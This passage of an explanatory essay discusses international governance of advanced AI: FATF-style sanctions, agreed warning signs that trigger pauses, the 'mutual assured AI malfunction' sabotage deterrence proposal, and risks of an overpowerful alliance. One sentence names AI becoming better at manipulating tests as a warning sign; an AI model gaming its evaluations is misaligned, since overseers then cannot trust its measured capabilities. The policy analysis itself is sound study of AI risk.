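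Sanctions on trade and finance can put pressure on countries that want nothing from the alliance. The Financial Action Task Force shows that a small organisation can apply this pressure. Its members review one another's laws against money laundering and publish a list of countries with serious failings. Banks are then more cautious about doing business with those countries, which makes it harder for the countries to trade and borrow. The organisation has blacklisted Iran and North Korea, but when Ukraine asked it to blacklist Russia, it only suspended Russia's membership. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a target has little reason to give in unless it expects that doing so will end them.

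Wagman proposes that the parties agree in advance on warning signs, each of which would require particular steps. For example, if AI began to do much more of the research on its successors, or became better at manipulating tests, developers would have to slow or pause certain work. The parties would then not have to argue about what to do in the middle of an emergency, but they could still disagree about whether a sign had appeared. If the agreed trigger had been a doubling of the speed of research, Anthropic could have denied that it had to slow down and a rival could have insisted that it did, because one indicator was at 1.97 and plausible estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to measure each sign and who would do it. They could also require a short pause whenever the result was in doubt, though this would cause more false alarms.

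The most extreme option is force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, perhaps by interfering with a training run, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could lead every side to hold back. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

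This threat might restrain a great power that ignores sanctions, but it is dangerous. A rival's progress toward superintelligence is harder to see than a missile launch, so a government would have to guess at it and might attack a harmless project or strike too late. The victim might retaliate, and could have nuclear weapons. Sabotage would also become harder as training required fewer chips, because a country could spread them over many hidden sites. An attack can also end inspections, as happened in Iran in 2025.

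### When does an alliance become a government?

An alliance can impose severe penalties without becoming a government. It remains an alliance if its members enforce the rules on their own companies through their own laws, apply penalties themselves and can leave, even if expulsion would be very damaging. For example, if several countries each passed the kind of speed-limit law Amodei wants, a small shared staff could compare their results without giving orders to anyone.

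For a country that refused to join Scher and colleagues' treaty, the coalition's sanctions and sabotage would amount to a law it never accepted, backed by force. The coalition would depend on its members' armies, and it couldn't safely use them against the United States or China. It would therefore govern weaker countries, while the strongest would obey only as long as they chose to. The coalition would fall short of a world government, but it could still abuse its power.

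Better algorithms could push even a cautious alliance in the same direction. Inspectors who can protect the world by visiting a few dozen huge data centres don't need much power over ordinary life. If the number of chips that posed a danger fell from 29,000 to 130, they would need access to thousands of sites. If they also had to stop people from discovering better methods, they would have to watch researchers too. The alliance would still have a single task, but it would need something like the policing that Bostrom imagined for "easy nukes". It could reduce the danger of these new powers by making each one expire unless members voted to renew it, though the case for renewal would grow stronger as the technology spread.

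The right to leave is the clearest safeguard against an oppressive alliance, but it is also an obvious loophole. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea used this provision while developing a nuclear bomb. A company that had kept its chips and saved up better algorithms might overtake everyone else in less time than that. Founders could require two years' notice, with inspections continuing until the member left, but a member that tried to leave sooner would then face the same penalties as one that broke the rules.
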